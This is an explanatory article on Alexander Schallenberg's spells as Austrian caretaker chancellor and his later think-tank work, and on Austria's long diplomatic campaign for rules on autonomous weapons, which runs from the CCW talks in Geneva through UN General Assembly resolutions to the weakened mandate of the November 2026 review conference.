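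The principle that one person should hold both jobs is sound enough, since a chancellor who does not lead his own party has to negotiate with someone who can replace him. But the jobs had been separate since October, when Schallenberg called close coordination with the party leader perfectly normal. He accepted the arrangement while that leader was Kurz and gave it up on the day Kurz left. Hofer's description of him as a "place holder" looks about right, although the place went to Nehammer, which was presumably not what Kurz had intended. Hafenecker's prediction that he would last only a few weeks was also right.

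### Seven weeks as a caretaker

The FPÖ won a parliamentary election for the first time in September 2024, taking nearly 29 per cent of the vote, ahead of the ÖVP with 26 and the SPÖ with 21. None of the other parties would make Kickl chancellor, so President Van der Bellen asked Nehammer to try to form a coalition with the SPÖ and NEOS. The three parties negotiated for weeks over how to close a large budget deficit, until NEOS walked out on 3 January 2025. UNB's *Austrian FM Schallenberg appointed as interim govt leader* attributes the collapse to NEOS's departure, but the ÖVP and SPÖ, which together had a majority of one seat, carried on for another day before they gave up too.

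Nehammer announced his resignation on 4 January. Van der Bellen then gave Kickl the chance to form a government, and Kickl "extended an olive branch" to the ÖVP (Euronews, 2025). The ÖVP, which had campaigned against him, agreed to talk. On 10 January, the president appointed Schallenberg to run the Chancellery in the meantime. Vienna.at's *Schallenberg Entrusted with Government Leadership After Nehammer's Departure* reports that Van der Bellen chose him because he was the longest-serving minister. Schallenberg stayed foreign minister, and one of his spokeswomen at the foreign ministry also spoke for him as chancellor.

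The 2025 appointment had a different legal basis from the one in 2021. The notice read out in the Austrian Parliament in October 2021 cited Article 70 of the constitution, under which the president appoints a regular chancellor, and Schallenberg gave up the foreign ministry. In 2025 the president used Article 71, which covers the time between governments. According to a Federal Chancellery cabinet paper, the outgoing ministers leave office and the president immediately entrusts them with continuing the administration, with one of them as chair. Nehammer's government had been working on this basis since October 2024, so Schallenberg took over a cabinet that had already resigned.

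An acting chancellor and his ministers bear the same legal responsibility as regular ones. They can issue regulations, represent Austria in EU meetings and send bills to parliament, and the constitution does not list anything that an acting chancellor may not do. The limits are mostly political. A caretaker government has no coalition agreement and often no majority, and by convention it leaves major reforms and important appointments to its successor. Schallenberg also had no budget for 2025, so the state was running on the provisional rules that Kogler had warned about in 2021. When he addressed the Nationalrat on 22 January, nobody expected it to pass any laws that day, according to VOL.AT's *Schallenberg Will Deliver Government Statement in the National Council Next Week*.

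Schallenberg told the members that he had neither expected nor sought to stand before them as head of government again, and that he was making a statement only because custom required it. He used the statement to set conditions for whoever came next. He said the rule of law, minority rights, free media, EU membership and respect for international law were not negotiable, and warned that a "drawbridge-up" mentality would damage exports and security. He did not mention Kickl or the FPÖ, but the party had campaigned on a "Fortress Austria", and most members must have understood the reference. He had gone to Brussels first, where he said that Austria would remain a reliable partner and that he expected others to respect its democratic process in return.

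VOL.AT reported that he had already said he did not want to be part of a government with Kickl. He had not always ruled out working with the FPÖ, and had helped negotiate the ÖVP's coalition with it in 2017. His refusal put him in an awkward position because his own party was negotiating to make Kickl chancellor. If the talks had succeeded, Schallenberg would have had to carry out the orderly handover he had promised by handing over to Kickl.

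Kickl gave up on coalition talks on 12 February after the two parties had fought over the ministries, above all the interior ministry. The ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS then resumed the talks they had abandoned in January and reached an agreement. While they were still negotiating, Schallenberg announced that he would not join the next government, whoever led it. He said that it was time for a change after almost six years and that he had thought the decision over carefully, according to Vienna.at's *Future Government Without Schallenberg*.

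On 3 March 2025 Christian Stocker, Nehammer's successor as ÖVP leader, became chancellor. DW reported that Andreas Babler of the SPÖ became his deputy and Meinl-Reisinger foreign minister. Vindobona's *Alexander Schallenberg's Farewell from Politics* (2025) describes Meinl-Reisinger's staff inspecting the foreign ministry while Schallenberg was still saying goodbye. It also calls him a "two-time interim chancellor". He was not legally an interim chancellor in 2021, but the label is a fair description of the politics.

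### Consultant and think-tank president

Schallenberg now has a consultancy that advises international companies on geopolitical and regulatory questions, according to the Delphi Economic Forum's speaker biography, *Alexander Schallenberg*. The biography does not name any clients.

His main public role is as president of the Europe's Futures Initiative (EFI), a think tank in Vienna. The ERSTE Foundation, the Austrian foundation behind the Erste banking group, announced it on 24 June 2025 in *Europe's Futures Initiative* (2025). EFI grew out of a fellowship programme the foundation had run since 2018 with the Institute for Human Sciences, a research institute in Vienna. Former fellows can become members and help decide what EFI works on. ERSTE Foundation's *Europe's Futures Initiative (EFI)* explains that Schallenberg and the board oversee EFI's money and strategy, while Francesco Rocchetti,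 previously secretary-general of the Italian think tank ISPI, runs it as director. ESI's *Vienna* (2025) records EFI's launch in December 2025. EFI planned to start work in early 2026.

In an ERSTE Foundation interview that November, *Three questions to Alexander Schallenberg* (2025), he said EFI should put experts in direct contact with policymakers instead of analysing a problem "in 100 different ways in a 100-page report". He said day-to-day politics had left too little room for long-term thinking. Former ministers often make this complaint, but he had also run the foreign ministry's planning unit, whose job was to think long-term.

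He had held most of the views he gave in the interview while in office. He called the Western Balkans the "litmus test" of whether the EU could act as a geopolitical power. He thought Europe had taken a "holiday from history" after the Cold War and welcomed the 19 per cent rise in EU members' defence spending from 2023 to 2024. Even if Putin ended the war tomorrow, he said, things would not go back to how they were. But he warned against sorting countries into friends and enemies, because "you cannot ghost or cancel other countries". He had defended keeping channels to Moscow open on similar grounds, although in the interview he was talking about Europe's partners in general.

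Kronen Zeitung's *Europa ist im Umgang mit Russland gespalten* (2026) reported on 4 December that Schallenberg saw Europe as divided over how to deal with Russia and had referred in particular to Poland and the Baltic states.

As minister he pressed for international rules on autonomous weapons, but he does not seem to have spoken publicly about them or about AI since he left office. His comments on defence have been about budgets and Europe's ability to protect itself. The Europe's Futures Initiative would be an obvious place for him to return to the subject, since it lists the "moral and geopolitical frontiers of technology" among the topics it wants to explore.

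## How did arms control and autonomous weapons come onto his agenda?

Schallenberg inherited the subject of autonomous weapons from the foreign ministry. Austria had called for a ban in April 2018, fourteen months before he became minister, and its diplomats had already helped bring about three disarmament treaties. He gave two speeches on the issue at the UN, held two conferences on it and described it in a phrase that newspapers around the world repeated. In 2021 he predicted a treaty within a few years, but none has been agreed so far.

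### The weapons and the veto

Once activated, an autonomous weapons system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person still decides to launch it, and may set the area, the time limit and the type of target, such as a tank or a radar. The weapon's sensors and software then pick out matching objects, so the person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Most of the drones in Ukraine are not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot steers them by video. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say drones that can strike on their own have appeared in some conflict zones but are not yet in wide use.

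States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty framework in Geneva with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts, which also decides by consensus, has held most of the discussions since 2017.

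All 193 UN members belong to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and decides by majority vote. Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states, but the Assembly can use them to start treaty negotiations.

### What he inherited

Austrian diplomats had twice helped negotiate a weapons treaty outside the CCW, where any party can veto a decision. In the mid-1990s the CCW's parties could agree only to restrict anti-personnel landmines, so a group of states led by Canada negotiated a complete ban outside the convention. Austria wrote the first draft of that treaty, which states signed in 1997. Ten years later the CCW's parties could not agree on cluster munitions, and Norway started a separate process in Oslo. Austria belonged to the core group and hosted one round of talks before states adopted the treaty in 2008.

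Nuclear weapons were harder to ban because the states that had them opposed any ban. In December 2014 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons and ended it with a pledge to work for a prohibition, which more than 120 states later supported. The General Assembly opened negotiations by majority vote, and 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. Schallenberg worked under Kurz in the ministry in those years, but his published CVs don't connect him with the nuclear talks. The official most closely identified with them is Alexander Kmentt, who headed the ministry's disarmament department and later wrote a book about the treaty's origins.

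The United States, Russia and China have joined none of these treaties. Supporters answer that a ban can make a weapon disreputable even among states that reject it. The use and trade of landmines did fall sharply after 1997, but a similar effect on nuclear weapons is much harder to see.

Austria first took up the issue of autonomous weapons in Geneva, as it had with mines. In August 2018, when Kneissl was minister, it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument to preserve human control over all essential functions of weapons systems. Both the proposal and the April call for a ban appear in a later parliamentary motion by Ernst-Dziedzic and Kugler (2020), *Verbot von autonomen Waffensystemen ohne menschliche Kontrolle („Killer-Robotern“)*.

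### Three minutes before midnight

Schallenberg took up the call for a ban on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in September 2019, saying that machines could not be allowed to decide over life and death. Austria already supported a ban, so he could repeat that position as an interim minister without starting anything new. In his 2020 speech he spoke of "digital humanism", the idea that people should shape technology according to human values instead of adapting themselves to it. The term was familiar in Vienna, where a group of academics had published a manifesto on it the year before. He returned to autonomous weapons in an interview that November.

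The motion came the same month from members of both coalition parties, Ewa Ernst-Dziedzic of the Greens and Gudrun Kugler of the ÖVP. They argued that a robot cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate, that even the best algorithms cannot tell a civilian or a wounded soldier from a legitimate target, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for the machine's mistakes. They also feared an arms race and faster escalation. The objection about identifying targets is the weakest of these, since better software could overcome it, but no improvement in software would settle who is responsible.

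The Nationalrat passed the motion unchanged on 24 February 2021. In the resolution, published under the same title (Austrian Parliament, 2021), the Nationalrat asked the government to work for a ban in both the CCW and the First Committee. It also wanted weapons that choose and attack targets without human control to remain ineligible for European Defence Fund money.

Schallenberg spent most of a three-minute speech on a different motion, defending Austria's record on press freedom against a NEOS member, before turning "very briefly" to autonomous weapons. The SPÖ member Robert Laimer had asked for a national law against producing them or moving them through Austria. Schallenberg (2021) replied that he wanted to go much further, to a worldwide ban, because an algorithm must not decide who lives or dies. He announced a conference in Vienna that autumn to start a process like the ones on landmines,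 cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and said he believed there would be a treaty in a few years.

This was a weak answer to Laimer, because Austria had passed its own laws against landmines and cluster munitions before the treaties on them existed, and a national law would not have required agreement in Geneva. The forecast's comparison with those weapons was also weaker than it looked. They had been maiming civilians for decades and many armies could manage without them, whereas autonomous weapons had few documented victims in 2021 and the big armies expected to need them. Autonomous weapons can also be harder for an inspector to recognise than landmines, since a drone that picks its own targets may differ from a piloted one only in its software.

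Because of the pandemic, the conference took place online in September 2021, less than four weeks before Schallenberg became chancellor. He was back in the foreign ministry by mid-December, when a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) ended without agreement to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Member states hold these conferences every five years to decide the convention's future.

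### From Geneva to New York

Austria now put more of its effort into the UN. In October 2022 it presented a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly on behalf of 70 states. According to a Nationalrat speech by the ÖVP member Minnich (2024), the Human Rights Council adopted by consensus a resolution that Austria had introduced with Panama. Vienna had also hosted the first meeting of the nuclear ban treaty's members in June 2022, which Kmentt chaired. The members condemned "any and all nuclear threats" but did not name Russia, which had invaded Ukraine four months earlier.

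The first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons followed in 2023. Austria introduced it with a group of 43 states, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The First Committee adopted it on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The full Assembly confirmed it in December as resolution 78/241. The resolution required the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others and report on them a year later, but it started no negotiations. The consultation gave states outside the CCW a say for the first time.

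### What was the "Oppenheimer moment"?

On 29 and 30 April 2024 Austria held the conference that the pandemic had prevented in 2021. It drew 144 states and about 1,000 participants, including officials, campaigners and people from the technology industry. Schallenberg told them that this was the "Oppenheimer moment" of their generation.

Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he helped draft an American plan to put nuclear energy under international control. Washington and Moscow could not agree on a plan, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the arms race was under way. Schallenberg argued that governments had missed their chance to control the bomb but could still control autonomous weapons, and that they would lose this chance once the major armies had built their forces around them. Minnich had told the Nationalrat much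 the same twelve days earlier, when he warned that time was running out. He also feared that autonomous systems might one day control nuclear weapons.

Christopher Nolan, who directed the 2023 film Oppenheimer, had already said that AI researchers were using the phrase about themselves. The film won the Oscar for best picture seven weeks before the conference. Schallenberg applied the phrase to governments instead of scientists, which better suits a call for a treaty.

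The comparison is good for timing but fits the weapons themselves less well. A nuclear bomb needs rare material and large plants that inspectors can find and count, while an autonomous weapon may need only a cheap drone, a commercial chip and some code. This makes early rules more urgent, since the weapons can spread quickly, but also harder to enforce. Oppenheimer's example is not very encouraging either. He saw the danger clearly and had influence with his government, but the plan failed because the two strongest powers did not trust each other.

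### From a ban to two tiers

By 2024 Austria's position had moved slightly from what Schallenberg promised in 2021. It now favoured the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons systems and regulate all others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had recommended rules of this kind in May 2021. It wanted to ban systems that target people and systems whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For the rest, it wanted limits on the type of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and a person able to intervene. Minnich described a looser version, which would regulate autonomous weapons internationally and completely ban those incompatible with legal rules, ethical principles and effective human control.

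The two-tier approach was a smaller change than the minister's talk of a worldwide ban suggests, because the diplomats' texts had always been narrower than that. The Nationalrat's resolution had opposed only weapons "without comprehensive human control", and the 2018 proposal with Brazil and Chile was about preserving control. The new approach added an explicit category for weapons that remain legal. Warships, for example, have long carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would react too slowly, and few countries with navies would sign a treaty that banned them.

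The drawback of the two-tier approach is that its effect depends on where the line between the tiers is drawn. "Effective human control" could mean that a person approves each strike, or that a person switched the weapon on that morning. Many states support the approach without agreeing on which meaning applies.

### The case against a treaty

According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, the United States largely wants each state to impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. That law already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would harm them out of proportion to the military gain, whatever the weapon. On this view, new rules are unnecessary and could be harmful if they ruled out machines that turned out to be more accurate than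 tired or frightened soldiers. The United States also promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than fifty states endorsed.

Even states that want rules may prefer to make them in the CCW, because Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all belong to it. A treaty without those countries would mainly bind states that were never going to build the weapons. Russia has objected to moving the debate to New York, arguing that a second forum would duplicate and weaken the first.

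Austria answers the legal argument by saying that existing law assumes a person weighs up an attack, but does not specify how much that person must know about what the machine will do. Austria thinks a treaty should fill this gap. It has also been more patient about the choice of forum than its critics suggest, and its resolutions never tried to take the subject away from Geneva. The 2024 resolution added talks in New York that were open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete its own text with a view to negotiations, according to the group's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

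Austria's legal answer is convincing. Its answer to the objection that the main producers would stay outside a treaty is weaker, because the landmine precedent has been losing force. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained on the 2024 resolution, as did China, India and Israel. The three Baltic states and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. These governments see giving up a weapon that Russia keeps as a military risk, and they do not consider a norm a substitute for the weapon.

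The voluntary route also has a weakness, because commitments can disappear as quickly as American support for the resolutions did. The United States supported those of 2023 and 2024 but opposed the one of 2025, after a change of president.

### Whose policy was it?

Austria first called for a ban on autonomous weapons under Schallenberg's predecessor Kneissl, an FPÖ nominee, and is still pressing for a treaty under his successor Meinl-Reisinger, a liberal. This continuity suggests that officials drove the policy, above all Kmentt, who had done the same work on nuclear weapons and whose department also dealt with autonomous weapons. Austria also used the same method of conferences, joint statements and majority votes that had produced the nuclear ban.

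Parliament had less influence, since Schallenberg had asked for a ban seventeen months before its resolution passed. The resolution did give the diplomats something to cite, and Minnich later called it a clear basis for Austria's position. Campaigners probably mattered more than Parliament. They had been working on the issue since 2012, and Ernst-Dziedzic and Kugler drew on their reports. Schallenberg told the Nationalrat that he had discussed his plans with a series of organisations in Geneva, and that they were delighted Austria was taking the lead.

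Schallenberg's own contribution was to draw attention to arms control and autonomous weapons. An ambassador can organise a conference, but a foreign minister can more easily attract other ministers and the press, and he kept doing so while also dealing with a pandemic and a war. He thanked the Nationalrat for its broad support, which suggests that he faced little political risk at home. He was a good advocate for a policy that others had designed, and Austria would probably have pursued it under another minister too, with less press coverage.

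### Two more years in Geneva

The latest First Committee resolution, in autumn 2026, received 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is seven more than the year before and almost the same as in 2023. Support is very broad but has not grown since the first vote.

The expert group in Geneva had worked since 2024 under a mandate to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states declared this text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September 2026, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026)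 reported doubts that there would be any agreement. The next day the group adopted a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The CCW's seventh review conference, from 16 to 21 November, was to decide whether to open negotiations, as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. According to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency quoted in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the EU's speaking rights, so the whole week was informal.

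*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate was weakened. A clear majority had backed talks on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which showed that states disputed them. During Friday night the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, under the text, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Rauf gives the same account of the final changes. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, also confirmed that some countries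 had objected to "negotiate".

States will therefore "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows but states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). That is close to the two-tier approach, although the mandate no longer includes the wording for it. The campaigners' disappointment still seems more justified than the ministry's satisfaction, because the mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be binding, and any party can block it.

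UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. Løvold thinks states that are serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW, while Rauf expects them to wait and see what the next two years produce. In 2021 Schallenberg had promised to follow the example of cluster munitions. Norway announced its own process on those weapons as soon as a CCW review conference failed in November 2006, and states adopted the treaty eighteen months later. Britain, France and Germany all joined it. Britain was not among the 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on autonomous weapons in October 2026. France and Germany were, but neither has committed to negotiating without the United States.
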